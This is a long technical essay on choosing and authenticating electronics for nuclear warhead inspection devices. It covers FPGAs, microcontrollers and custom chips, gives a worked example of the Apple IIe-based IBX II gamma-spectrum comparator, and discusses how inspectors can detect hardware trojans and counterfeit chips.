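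The two sides disagree largely because they assumed different software. Landry and colleagues compared the simple processors with one computer running a multitasking operating system, which shares the processor among several programs. Geelhood and colleagues preferred a minimal operating system or none. If one short program can read each detector in turn, the strongest argument for several processors no longer applies, and a single processor also has no internal network to check. If the detectors must be handled at the same moment, separate identical processors are probably easier to understand than a system for sharing one.

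### Microcontrollers

A board built around a microcontroller needs fewer chips and tracks than a PC, and its program can run without an operating system. The inspector has to check the chip, the complete program, and any unused memory or ports. The ATmega2560 in the UK-Norway device, for instance, has 256 kilobytes of program memory and four serial ports, which is more than a simple comparison needs.

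Whether such a chip is fast enough depends on the circuit in front of it. IBX digitised the detector signal 125 million times a second. At 16 MHz, the ATmega2560 would receive about eight samples per clock cycle, too many to process. An analogue circuit can instead hold the peak of each pulse until a slow converter has measured it, so the processor receives one number per gamma ray. At 3,000 gamma rays a second, a 16 MHz chip then has more than 5,000 clock cycles for each. A few extra analogue parts can therefore avoid the need for a much larger digital chip.

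The manufacturer could have altered the processor, and anyone with access to the board could have loaded a different program. Geelhood and colleagues were willing to accept a standard processor without seeing its internal code under three conditions. The code had to be part of the chip's fixed circuitry, the equipment designer had to be unable to change it without destroying the chip, and the product had to have a mass market so that an inspector could buy another copy for comparison. These conditions protect well against a chip made specially for one customer, but not against a fault in every copy. To plant such a fault, though, a manufacturer would have to guess how an inspection device would use the chip.

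### What an FPGA can do

An FPGA contains many small logic cells with programmable connections between them. A simple cell might have four inputs and a table of 16 stored bits, one for each combination of inputs. A designer can give the cell any of 65,536 functions by filling in the table. A configuration file, or *bitstream*, sets all the tables and connections. The configured FPGA behaves like a circuit and does not have to fetch instructions from a program, although a designer can also use the cells to build a processor.

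Because the cells work in parallel, an FPGA can process signals that would overwhelm a small microcontroller. The original IBX shows this advantage, and also how easily an FPGA design grows. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser built it on the Red Pitaya, a $260 computer board with a fast analogue-to-digital converter (*Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, 2016). Without the detector, the device cost about $700. Readings arrived at about 220 megabytes a second, far too fast to store in full. The FPGA kept the latest 16,384 samples in a loop of memory and checked them for a pulse. When it detected one, it saved 384 samples, or about three microseconds of signal, for software to collect.

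In one test, Kütt and colleagues used a cobalt-60 source to represent a genuine warhead. To represent a fake, they placed a weak caesium-137 source beside it, which raised the count rate by about 7%. The program converted each spectrum into a running total, from low energy to high, and found the largest gap between that curve and the template's. This gap averaged 0.004 for the genuine item and 0.016 for the fake. With a threshold of 0.010, the device reliably told them apart in 50 one-minute measurements of each.

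The comparison in IBX took about five lines of code, but it ran alongside Python scripts and a C++ program under a version of Linux, on a dual-core processor with 512 megabytes of memory. The speed of the memory card limited the device to about 3,000 pulses a second, a rate that a microcontroller with a suitable analogue circuit could also handle. Kütt and colleagues intended IBX as a cheap platform for experiments and did not propose using it on real warheads. They considered the Red Pitaya an interim choice because its manufacturer had not published the whole board design, and suggested that a later version might do all the work in the FPGA and drop the processor.

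Sandia chose an FPGA because it is flexible enough to run different measurements and has fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*).

### The advantage of a blank chip

A general-purpose FPGA has no set function when it leaves the factory. To turn a fail into a pass, a trojan in the chip would have to identify which cells hold the comparison and which pin drives the green lamp, and the inspection designers may not have chosen either by then. The parties can make the attack harder still by using chips made before they agreed on the design, and by rerunning the layout software shortly before use so that the same circuit occupies different cells.

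Kütt and Glaser make a related argument for using 1970s processors, whose makers could not have foreseen their use in a warhead inspection. The argument is weaker for a current FPGA, because its maker is still producing chips and could alter a later batch after reading the published design.

The argument also covers only the general-purpose cells. Every FPGA has fixed circuits as well, such as those that load the configuration and connect the pins. A trojan in the loading circuit could wait for a signal and then accept a different configuration, and its designer would not need to understand the original one. On a chip such as the Zynq-7010 in IBX, the fixed circuits include a complete processor.

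The published description of an FPGA may also be incomplete. French, Schmidt and Dasu (2017), in *Initial Approaches for Discovery of Undocumented Functionality in FPGAs*, probed one type of arithmetic block in a running Xilinx Virtex-5 and worked out the functions of 1,136 undocumented modes. A configurable block naturally has more possible settings than a manual describes, so these modes don't imply sabotage. But a dishonest designer could use one in a configuration file, and an inspector who relied on the manual would not know what it did.

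### Checking the configuration

An FPGA leaves the factory blank, so much of the inspector's work shifts from the factory to the configuration file. Manufacturers often keep the format of these files secret, so an inspector cannot work out the circuit simply by reading one. *F(PGA) Tour*, a presentation for designers who want to protect information, recommends hiding it in FPGAs because they are so hard to reverse engineer, but that difficulty is a serious disadvantage in an inspection device.

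Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the British nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem together. In 2016 Brotz and colleagues set out a framework for comparing FPGAs with custom chips and general-purpose processors, and followed an FPGA from initial design through use to shutdown. The laboratories' joint report, *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), deals mainly with an inspector who must gain confidence in equipment from the host. The laboratories expect its conclusions to apply also to a host who must trust equipment from the inspector.

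The step-by-step comparisons that Brotz described for a circuit board also apply to an FPGA. An engineer writes code that describes the circuit in a hardware description language, and the inspector compares this code with the agreed requirements. Software then converts the code into a netlist, which the inspector compares with the code. More software places the circuit on the chip and produces the configuration file, and the inspector must establish that this file matches the netlist. An exact comparison can then show whether the chip has received the accepted file.

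The conversion software presents the same problem as Thompson's compiler. It is large, it often comes from the chip's manufacturer, and an altered version could add a circuit that is not in the source code. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, a paper on the company Luna's technology for opening up configuration files, applies much the same standard as Brotz, that the device should perform the function its designer described and no other. An inspector who can recover the circuit from the file has less need to trust the software that made it. But in 2019, two years after the joint report, Brotz still listed comparing configuration files with netlists among the tasks that needed research.

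Testing a programmed FPGA is a poor way to authenticate it. Hurd (2014), in *FPGA Authentication*, noted that functional testing can be difficult, and a hidden switch could stay inactive throughout the tests.

The inspector must also confirm that the chip still holds the accepted configuration when the measurement begins. One method is to read the configuration out and compare every bit. *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019), a Sandia patent, describes another method that avoids the readout. The designer adds a small verifier circuit to the configuration. The FPGA and an external checking device share a new key, which starts a matching sequence generator in each. If the FPGA is running the accepted configuration, the two outputs agree. The inspector would still have to be sure that nobody could keep the verifier circuit and change the rest of the configuration.

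Accessories can also contain FPGAs. In the Los Alamos machine of 2000, one worked with an input-output card in the computer that compared the results with the thresholds. Geelhood and colleagues pointed out that somebody would have to authenticate the FPGA's programming too, even though it only passed signals along.

### One-time or reprogrammable FPGAs

Programming a one-time-programmable FPGA typically makes permanent connections inside it. A common type of reprogrammable FPGA stores its configuration in memory that loses its contents without power, so it has to reload the configuration from another chip each time it starts. An attacker could also interfere with that chip or its connection to the FPGA.

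Geelhood and colleagues preferred the one-time type because its contents are harder to change after authentication. They wanted the designer to disable further programming but let the inspector read the contents. Many commercial FPGAs have a setting that blocks such reading to stop competitors from copying a design, and this setting would have to stay off. The host may also object to the reading, because on some chips it includes working memory. The parties should therefore read out the configuration before a secret measurement and avoid doing so afterwards.

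With the one-time type, every correction requires a new chip. Engineers can develop the circuit on a reprogrammable chip and move it to a one-time chip when the design is final, but they then have to compare the two versions because the chips use different configuration files.

Sandia's recent project chose the reprogrammable type. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues had complained in *Open Radiation Monitoring* that each trusted system typically costs a great deal to develop and then performs only one task. With a reprogrammable barrier, the parties could keep the same hardware and its authentication procedures when they changed the detector, though they would still have to check each new configuration.

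*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) uses this flexibility to divide control of the machine between the host and the inspector. As in TRIS, a "red" side processes the secret data and passes an agreed result to a "black" side, which communicates with the user. In the new design, the host supplies the red hardware, the inspector supplies its configuration, and each party provides its own black side. This can make the host more confident that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter and the inspector more confident about how it calculates the result.

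The host will want to examine the inspector's configuration before allowing it near a warhead, and could then prepare hardware to defeat it. The inspector is better protected if the host has to hand over the hardware, under seal, before seeing the final configuration. The project was still under way in 2024, when Polack, Brotz and colleagues presented it to other specialists in *Progress Towards the Development of a Modular Reprogrammable Information Barrier*.

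### Custom chips and ordinary logic

A custom chip (ASIC) can contain exactly the circuit that the measurement needs, and nobody can reconfigure it. But its manufacturer receives the complete design and knows which wire carries the verdict. The inspector also cannot buy an independent copy, because the chip has no mass market. For an ASIC, Geelhood and colleagues would have required the schematics, the layout, the masks (the stencils that define the circuit during manufacture) and the production records. They preferred an FPGA, as long as the inspector could verify its programming.

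That preference depends on what the inspector can do with spare samples. The reverse-engineering companies that Karpius and Williams had in mind can take an ASIC apart and reconstruct its schematic. If the chip is small and has coarse features, this may be easier than interpreting a secret FPGA format. The parties must still destroy some chips and have good reason to believe that the one in the machine is the same as those they took apart.

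Some functions need no complex chip. Karpius and Williams proposed counting neutron pairs and triples with standard logic chips of the 7400 series, a family from the 1960s. Their circuit passes each pulse along a chain of one-bit stores so that it can compare the pulse with later ones. A chain covering 64 microseconds in steps of one microsecond needs 64 stores. The design would take up much more space than an FPGA, but this part of it would contain no software or configuration file. They would have used an FPGA only in the prototype, to make changes easier.

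The following choices assume that the inspector can examine the design and test spare parts:

| What the device has to do | Hardware to try first | What the inspector must check | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count pulses and compare the total with a fixed number | Standard logic chips | Every chip and connection | Chip suppliers; anyone who held the board |
| Compare simple spectra, or calculate a ratio from one number per pulse | Mass-market microcontroller without an operating system | Chip, complete program, compiler, spare memory and ports | Chip maker; compiler supplier; anyone who could load a program |
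| Process a fast stream of samples with a settled design | One-time-programmable FPGA without a built-in processor | Source design, conversion software, configuration file, loaded contents, fixed circuits | Chip maker; software supplier; whoever programmed the chip |
| Process fast signals with a design that will change | Reprogrammable FPGA without a built-in processor | The same items for each new design, plus the loading path and contents before each use | The same parties, plus anyone with access to the stored configuration |
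| Perform one fixed function when no standard part is suitable | Small ASIC with coarse features and many spare samples | Masks, layout and dismantled samples | Manufacturer, which knows the function |
| Run a large existing program that nobody can shorten | PC, for demonstrations and unclassified tests | Operating system, firmware, every card, application and compiler | Any of its many suppliers; the last party to hold it alone |

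## Worked example: a warhead-checking device built on a 1970s processor

White argued in 2001 that, all else being equal, an Intel 80386 suits an inspection device better than a Pentium 4, because simpler hardware is easier to authenticate and certify. Kütt and Glaser's IBX II compares gamma-ray spectra on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor is ten years older than the 80386 and has 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 act only as resistors. Sandia's TRIS performs much the same comparison on a processor that Kütt and Glaser estimate has about 4 million transistors.

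The Apple IIe has eight slots for extra circuit boards. Kütt and Glaser designed two boards for these slots, one to power the radiation detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. They chose the Apple because it is well documented and easy to extend, which suits a prototype. A device for real inspections could leave out most of the computer.

### From gamma ray to spectrum

The detector is a sodium-iodide crystal attached to a photomultiplier tube. When a gamma ray deposits energy in the crystal, the crystal emits a flash of light containing about 38,000 photons per MeV (1,000 keV) deposited. Some of this light knocks electrons out of a coating in the tube, and the tube multiplies each electron into roughly 10 million. The more energy the gamma ray deposits, the larger the pulse of current.

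The second card amplifies the pulse and smooths it with filters, so that a 3 MeV gamma ray produces a peak of about 10 volts. A 1 MHz processor is far too slow to follow the pulse's shape, so a peak-hold circuit holds the highest voltage steady while a converter chip, an AD1674 from Analog Devices, measures it. The converter gives a 12-bit result, but the 6502 reads only the 8 most significant bits, which gives 256 channels, each about 12 keV wide. The processor adds one to the count in the matching channel and resets the circuit for the next pulse.

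Ignoring four bits loses little information with this detector. The crystal spreads the 662 keV line of caesium-137 over 6.8% of its energy, or 45 keV. That is already about four channels, so finer channels would mostly record this spread in more detail.

The converter's control logic uses only basic gates and a decoder from the 7400 series. In the UK-Norway device, a small second microcontroller handled the timing of the analogue circuit. Kütt and Glaser objected that somebody would have to authenticate that chip too.

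A photomultiplier's amplification drifts with temperature and supply voltage, so gamma rays of the same energy do not always land in the same channel. To correct for this, Kütt and Glaser surrounded the crystal with twelve one-inch pieces of welding rod that contain thorium. Thorium's decay products include thallium-208, which emits a gamma ray at 2.614 MeV. The program searches for the resulting peak with a window of fixed width. If the average channel of the counts in the window is above the window's centre, the peak is higher up, so the program moves the window up. When the average and the centre coincide, the program rescales the spectrum to put the peak in channel 226.

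The builder prepares a lookup table once to correct for the uneven response of the detector and its circuits. The peak search and scaling need only whole-number multiplication and division. The calibration does not have to be exact, because the device compares its own measurements with one another, so a consistent error affects both sides of the comparison.

### Comparing twelve numbers

The program then combines the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the 12 bins of the template:

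χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, for *i* = 1 to 12

Here *Mᵢ* is the count in bin *i* for the inspected item, and *Tᵢ* is the count in the same bin for the template. The item passes if χ² (chi-squared) is below an agreed threshold.

Dividing by *Tᵢ* accounts for the randomness of radioactive decay. A bin that averages *T* counts typically varies by about the square root of *T* from one measurement to the next, so each term averages about 1 for a genuine item. Because the machine always stops at the same total, only 11 of the 12 bins can vary freely, and χ² averages about 11.

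Suppose one bin of the template holds 20,000 counts and a fake adds another 1,000. Chance would typically move that bin by about 141. The extra counts contribute 1,000² / 20,000 = 50 to χ². The other bins must lose 1,000 counts between them, which adds about 4 if they share the loss in proportion. With the usual 11 from random variation, χ² is about 65. A shift of 1,300 counts, half a percent of the spectrum, would raise χ² to just over 100.

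For a given percentage difference between two spectra, the excess in χ² grows in proportion to the number of counts. A longer measurement would therefore catch subtler fakes, but it would also start to reject genuine warheads that differ slightly in age or manufacture. The parties would have to negotiate the threshold and the number of counts together, and they would need data on how much genuine warheads of the same type vary.

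Kütt and Glaser wrote the program in assembly language. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes long, or roughly 2,000 instructions. It needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory, including 512 bytes for the spectrum at two bytes per channel.

### The speed limit

Detecting a peak, converting it and storing the result takes about 50 microseconds, or 50 ticks of the processor's clock. The device cannot register another pulse during that time, so it can record at most 1 / 0.00005 = 20,000 counts a second.

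The practical limit is lower because gamma rays arrive at random. If they arrive at an average rate *r*, and the device is busy for a time *t* after each one, the chance that at least one more arrives during that time is

P = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 counts a second from a typical inspection at one metre. At that rate, *rt* is 2,000 × 0.00005 = 0.1, and the chance of an overlap is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The device misses most of the overlapping pulses. A pulse that arrives before the circuit has captured the previous pulse's peak can also raise the recorded voltage and put the count in too high a channel.

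If the device simply ignores every pulse that arrives while it is busy, it records *r* / (1 + *rt*) counts a second. Each measurement ends at 262,144 counts (2¹⁸):

| Gamma rays per second | Chance of overlap | Counts recorded per second | Time for 262,144 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | 488 | 9 minutes |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 1,818 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5,000 | 22% | 4,000 | 66 seconds |
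| 20,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 26 seconds |

Collecting 262,144 counts at 2,000 a second would take 131 seconds even without losses, so a typical measurement lasts two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser note that the χ² test can work with hundreds of counts, but they collect many more so that the program can locate the calibration line, which averaged only about 130 counts in its central channel.

Stopping at a fixed count leaks a little information. A stronger source reaches the total sooner, so an inspector with a stopwatch could work out how strongly the warhead radiates. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the device should wait until an agreed time has passed before showing the result.

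### The test on laboratory sources

As in the test of the original IBX, Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 to stand in for the genuine warhead and cobalt-60 with weak caesium-137 for the fake. The cobalt sat 35 mm from the crystal. The caesium was four times as far away, at 140 mm, which reduced its intensity at the crystal to about a sixteenth of what it would have been beside the cobalt. They measured each arrangement 150 times and used the average for the genuine one as the template. The χ² values fell into two clearly separate groups, divided by a threshold of 100, which they chose arbitrarily.

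With no errors in 150 attempts, the true error rate for either item could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence, though the wide gap between the groups suggests it is much lower. The more serious limitation is that the two items were easy to describe and did not vary. A real template would come from one warhead and apply to others, and a real cheat would choose materials to imitate the template rather than add a source with a prominent line of its own.

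Kütt and Glaser also compared IBX II with the Osprey, a modern commercial analyser. They measured sodium-22 and caesium-137 with both systems, 150 times each, and combined the Osprey's 4,096 channels into 256. The average spectra were essentially identical. The resolution of IBX II was 6.8% at 662 keV and 3.6% at 2,614 keV. The crystal determines these figures, not the electronics. For this type of detector, the old computer therefore produces spectra of almost the same quality as the modern analyser.

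The 2019 experiment used no nuclear material, but Glaser and his co-authors later published 100 measurements of a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, made at the Device Assembly Facility in August 2017. All 100 passed, with results well below the threshold of 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in 1,000 measurements. Their description of the equipment refers to the earlier IBX, so the data may be more a test of the detector and the statistics than of the Apple. They reported no measurements of an imitation ball, so the results don't show how well the method would detect one.

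### Why an old chip is hard to rig

An attacker has to know something about the program a processor will run to rig it to turn a fail into a pass. Kütt and Glaser find it implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s or early 1980s built in a flaw that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed, and that nobody has noticed the flaw since. They add that such a limited processor leaves little room for a hidden function. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that a backdoor would be "basically" impossible in a chip this simple.

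The argument works well against a backdoor aimed at warhead inspections. It works less well against a general one, such as a circuit that detects a certain series of bytes and then runs whatever follows as a program. Such a circuit would work in any computer, so its designer could have built it without knowing anything about arms control.

To guard against that possibility, the inspector has to rely on the scrutiny the 6502 has received. The Visual 6502 project photographed the silicon and reconstructed the complete circuit, which would have exposed an extra circuit in the photographed chip. The Monster 6502 project built a working copy from individual transistors. The 6502 responds to 105 instruction codes that its manual leaves undefined, but hobbyists have worked out what they do, and an inspector can check that a 4,000-byte program uses none of them.

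These reconstructions also have to replace the original schematic, which the designers drew by hand in 1974. According to Archaeology Magazine, the schematic's creator no longer knows where it is. An inspector can therefore compare a 6502 only with what others have found in other 6502s.

### A modern chip in an old package

A chip's age is a safeguard only if the chip really is old. Manufacturers may have made ten billion 6502s, and production continues, so someone who has read the 2019 paper could now prepare an altered batch. Kütt and Glaser showed five examples of the chip when they presented the device at a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017. The oldest was a Synertek chip from 1978, another came from a 1982 Atari arcade machine, and the newest was a Rockwell chip from 2012. The argument from age covers all five if these dates are right, but the dates are printed on the packages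 and could be faked.

A reader of Hackaday (2018), an electronics website that covered the talk, pointed out that a modern processor and storage could fit on a chip that looked like a 6502 in an X-ray. The dimensions support the objection. The silicon measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, and Kütt and Glaser say its features are about 600 times the size of those from a modern 14-nanometre process. If every dimension shrank by that factor, the whole 6502 would fit in a square about 7 micrometres across, slightly less than one 8-micrometre feature of the original. Real circuits do not shrink so neatly, but a forger who copied the coarse pattern to pass the X-ray would still have ample space for a second processor beneath or between its lines.

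Ordinary criminals already fake old chips. *WARNING*, a forum post for people who build replicas of the Apple-1, reports that sellers grind the part number off a chip and replace it with the number of a rare one. Buyers who test such a chip will usually notice that it doesn't work, but a state trying to defeat an inspection would make a fake that works.

Kütt and Glaser listed four ways to establish that a 6502 is genuine and remarked that only one needs to work. The inspector could image the silicon without destroying the chip, date the chip or its package with forensic methods, obtain proof of the chip's origin, or test its logic. Logic tests are the least promising because a hidden switch can stay inactive throughout them. Dating the package is not enough, since a forger can put new silicon in an old package. Dating the silicon would address this problem if somebody develops a reliable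 method. Proof of origin helps only if nobody had a chance to swap the chip along the way.

The Hackaday reader preferred to load a trusted processor design into an FPGA. This is feasible because FPGA versions of the 6502 already exist. But a new FPGA would lack the protection that an old chip's age provides, and using any FPGA would again require checking a configuration file in a secret format.

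### The other parts of the machine

The 6502 processor contains only a small share of the transistors in an Apple IIe. The computer's 64 kilobytes of working memory use one transistor for each of the 524,288 bits, more than 120 times as many as the 6502 has. These memory transistors form a regular grid, so they are easier to inspect than one would expect from their number. Two custom Apple chips are a bigger problem. One controls which memory location the processor reaches, so an altered copy could give the processor different instructions.

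The program and its data occupy about a twelfth of the working memory, and the rest could hold an old spectrum or a hidden program. The computer also has a keyboard connection, a floppy-disk drive and permanent memory containing built-in software. IBX II loads its program from the disk and can save spectra there, which was useful for collecting hundreds of test measurements. In an inspection, however, the host would regard saving spectra to disk as a way to carry secrets out of the room.

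Kütt and Glaser gave the prototype two modes. In inspection mode it lights only a green or red lamp, while in demonstration mode it also displays the spectrum and χ². The demonstration mode helps explain the machine, but having two modes conflicts with the PNNL guideline that the machine should not be able to detect which mode it is in.

The Apple's age does not protect against a fault in the new cards. The converter chip is particularly important because it is the processor's only source of information about the warhead. An altered converter could deliver a stored series of pulse heights, and the processor would analyse them correctly and light the green lamp. The power card carries a closed commercial module, the CAEN A7505P, which supplies about 1,000 volts to the photomultiplier. An inspector cannot see inside it, and its interference could reach the detector signal. Kütt and Glaser used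 the module mainly for safety and expect that a builder could easily replace it with separate parts.

Kütt and Glaser proposed leaving out much of the remaining hardware. A single-purpose computer would need only a 6502 or a similar old processor, some working memory and some permanent memory. Punched cards could replace the permanent memory, so people could see the program as holes in paper. They also considered a metal enclosure to block radio signals, and suggested letting the inspector bring the device or acquire it jointly with the host, on the grounds that such limited hardware offers little capacity for stealing secrets. The host would still have to accept a foreign device near a warhead, and would probably want to keep it afterwards.

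### What the simplicity costs

Like the original IBX, IBX II cannot measure the isotopic ratio of plutonium. Even with a germanium detector, the two plutonium lines would usually fall in the same 12 keV channel. Reading all 12 bits from the converter would give channels less than 1 keV wide, and the Apple has enough memory for them. But the detector and software needed for this measurement would remove most of the device's advantage.

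Polack and colleagues compared the parts that four other inspection systems need, and their list shows how many measurements are out of reach:

| System | What it measures | What it needs that IBX II lacks |
|---|---|---|
| TRADS | Minimum mass of plutonium and other attributes | High-purity germanium detector and more detailed analysis |
| MC-15 | Neutrons that arrive in groups | 15 helium-filled tubes and a separate count for each time window |
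| CONFIDANTE | Whether two objects look the same in fast neutrons | A circuit that recognises neutrons by the shape of the pulse, and a separate count for each rotation position |

The neutron systems depend on information that IBX II discards. It records the height of each pulse but not its shape or exact time. After each pulse it records nothing for 50 microseconds, about as long as the interval in which related neutrons arrive.

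Kütt and Glaser also ignore gamma rays below 150 keV, because a container or thin shield can absorb them and a host could easily manipulate them. This is sensible for plutonium, which emits many stronger lines. Highly enriched uranium is harder to measure this way, since its main line is at 186 keV, just above the cut-off, and a container weakens that line too. Such a device might therefore give little information about a warhead part made only of uranium.

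Using 12 bins keeps the program short but gives a cheating host fewer numbers to match. Glaser and Barak's group accept that there are ways to defeat passive measurements such as this one, though they consider them less straightforward than they look. They would use the template test as a first check on every item and follow it with more involved measurements, perhaps on a random selection of items.

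### Templates on punched cards

A template must be kept from one inspection to the next. TRIS stores it electronically and signs it as a whole, so the host cannot show the inspector any part of it. Glaser and colleagues proposed punching the template into a card instead. The secret numbers would then enter electronic memory only while the machine was on, and a simple electromechanical reader could transfer them.

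Each card holds 512 bits. The 12 bins take 24 bits each, or 288 in total. Another 208 are padding, which the host chooses freely, and the last 16 are a checksum that detects reading errors. The host first measures one of its warheads in private and punches the card. The inspector then selects a reference warhead, for example from a missile, and the device reads the card and displays a 512-bit hash of its contents, calculated with the public method SHA3-512. The device compares the reference warhead with the card, and if the warhead passes, both sides accept the card as valid. At every later inspection, the inspector checks that the device displays the same hash.

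The host cannot realistically alter the numbers without changing the hash, and the inspector cannot calculate the numbers from the hash. The inspector could guess likely spectra and calculate a hash for each, but the padding multiplies the number of possibilities by 2²⁰⁸.

The scheme protects the template much better than it protects the machine. The same device reads the card, calculates the hash and displays it, so an altered device could show the expected hash while using different numbers. Somebody also has to write and check the software for SHA3-512, which the original program did not need. Glaser and colleagues would prefer to recognise the card by unique physical features, without any calculation, but had no method for this.

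Storing a template on a paper card lets the parties reveal only part of it. They can cover the card with a mask that has windows over the positions they want to expose. For instance, if a bin contains fewer than 8,192 counts, the first 11 of its 24 bits are zero. A window over those positions lets the inspector confirm this upper limit without learning the actual count. If the host later agrees to reveal more, the parties only have to cut a new mask, and the card, its hash and the software stay the same.

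A mask can also help detect tampering with the calibration. A host might hide a radioactive source near the detector to mislead the program that looks for the thorium line. That line dominates bin 11, which covers 2,500 to 2,750 keV. Both sides know how strong the welding rods are, so a mask that exposes all of bin 11 lets the inspector judge whether the count is plausible.

### Work since 2019

When the 2019 paper came out, Glaser challenged others to make the device simpler or to defeat it. Three years later, he still showed the prototype in a lecture in Bochum, *Keeping Secrets at a Distance* (Glaser, 2022), under the heading "something old". His new projects mostly try to avoid trusted electronics. In one, an inspector visits a storage room once and records how it responds to many radio signals. Later, the inspector sends some of these signals remotely and compares the responses, which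 change if anything in the room moves by about 3 mm. This can show that stored objects have stayed in place, but not that they are warheads.

The analogue device that Kowitt and colleagues described in 2026 comes closer to meeting the challenge because it has no processor or stored program. They argue that vintage computers ease the problem without removing it, because somebody still has to authenticate both. Their device makes a different measurement, however. A generator fires short bursts of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at 8.8 electronvolts. The voltage on a steadily charging capacitor serves as the clock. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the burst, and a row of lamps shows the total in binary. A second measurement,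 between 95 and 105 microseconds, covers energies at which neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly.

The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The inspector sees the counts themselves, so a uranium foil of secret thickness hides what they would otherwise reveal about the object. Raw detector pulses, the most sensitive data, pass through only 15 components.

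The result comes from two days on which the neutron generator was stable. On another day its output changed by more than 15%, and Kowitt and colleagues left those data out of the comparison. Like Kütt and Glaser, they have not yet worked out how to authenticate the high-voltage supply, and they leave the detector, cables and generator connection for later work. Their circuit is also harder to adapt than a computer. Checking a different isotope would mean adjusting or replacing components, whereas a computer would need only new software, which both sides would then have to check.

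## Publish the design in enough detail to rebuild it

Glaser could challenge others to simplify or defeat IBX II because he and Kütt had published its circuits. Anyone can download the schematics of both cards and the measured spectra. Manufacturers sometimes call a product "open" after releasing much less. For authentication, the documents should let an inspector account for every part of the device and build a copy without the host's help.

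### What an inspector does with each document

Russia was going to build the Mayak equipment, so American inspectors would have depended on the documents that came with it. Geelhood and colleagues listed what they wanted, in English and preferably in electronic form with a paper backup. These are the main items and what an inspector can do with them:

| Document | Use |
|---|---|
| Functional description and design documents | Learn what each part is for, and question any part without a stated purpose |
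| Schematics | Trace every path that leads to the pass and fail lamps |
| Board layout files | Order the same board from another factory and compare the copper tracks |
| Parts list and manufacturers' data sheets | Identify each chip by its markings, buy another copy and look for functions that the device does not need |
| Wiring diagrams and enclosure drawings | Spot an extra cable or a space that could hold a hidden part |
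| Source code for the main program and every programmable chip | Read the program and search for every instruction that can light the green lamp |
| Compiler, libraries and build instructions | Rebuild the program and compare it with the installed one |
| Explanations of algorithms and data formats | Write a separate program and compare its results on the same data |
| Test and calibration procedures, with results | Repeat the tests on another copy and investigate any difference |
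| Purchase history, with lot numbers and production runs | Find spare parts from the same batch and notice a part from an unexpected source |

Some of these documents are harder to falsify than others. Geelhood and colleagues pointed out that a host that hides a switch in the software will not mention it in the overview. The source code has to contain the switch, however, because the compiler makes the program from it. If the host deleted the switch from the copy it hands over, the program that the inspector builds from that copy would differ from the one in the machine.

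The inspector needs the same compiler and the same version of every library. The guidelines ask for a build date that is easy to extract, and if the compiler writes this date into the program, the inspector has to reproduce it too.

Layout files have some of the same value because the factory makes the board from them. A schematic is less reliable, since someone could leave a connection out of the drawing without affecting the board. Data sheets can also be incomplete. For example, French and colleagues found undocumented FPGA modes.

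Even complete source code can mislead a reader. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The 2015 task was to write such code for an imaginary information barrier, as Kütt and colleagues noted. An inspector can write a second program from the description of the algorithm and compare its results with the original's, but the results may match on all ordinary data if the misbehavior depends on a rare trigger.

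### Disclosed, published or rebuilt

A host can disclose everything on the list to only the other treaty parties, without publishing it. Their engineers can then authenticate the machine, and third countries learn nothing about it. However, the parties depend entirely on their own engineers to find any faults.

A design is *published* if anyone can read it. The UK-Norway team put the schematics and software for its plutonium device on a public website.

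Publishing a design is most useful when people with no connection to the designers have rebuilt the device from it. Rebuilding tests whether the documents are complete, because a copy that lacks an essential part or instruction will not work. It does not by itself reveal hidden additions to the host's machine, because the copy works without them. But the builders can compare that machine with their clean copy, and an extra chip or connection should show up as a difference.

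### The partly open Red Pitaya

The Red Pitaya, the board that Kütt and colleagues used in the first IBX, is open in some layers and closed in others. Its makers raised money on Kickstarter by promising "open instruments for everyone". Its software and the source code of its FPGA modules are open, but Kütt and Glaser class the processor, the FPGA's configuration file and the board's circuit as proprietary.

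An inspector can read how the board is supposed to detect a pulse and compare two spectra. But without the board's circuit design, the inspector cannot tell whether an unexpected track is a fault, an addition or a normal part of the board, and no other factory can make a matching board. The closed processor could also change the result of a program that the inspector has read in full.

Kütt and colleagues made the second circuit board in IBX themselves and published its design. That board carried a closed high-voltage module, so it too was only partly open. A useful description of such a device would list how open each layer is, because one closed part with access to the verdict can undo the benefit of publishing the rest.

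### How outsiders reconstructed the 6502

Outsiders had no usable circuit diagram of the 6502, so enthusiasts worked the circuit out from the chip. In the summer of 2009, the Visual 6502 project photographed the surface of one 6502, according to the project's page *Photos of MOS 6502D*. Its members then stripped off the metal and polysilicon layers, which contain the wiring and the transistors' control electrodes, and photographed the silicon underneath. They aligned the two images and traced the shapes in each layer.

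*Visualizing a classic CPU in action* describes how James, Silverman and Silverman turned those shapes into a network of wires and transistors that a computer could simulate. Russ Cox reports in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that the map had only eight errors. The team also mapped the chip that connected the 6502 to the television in the Atari 2600 games console. A simulation of both chips together ran real Atari games.

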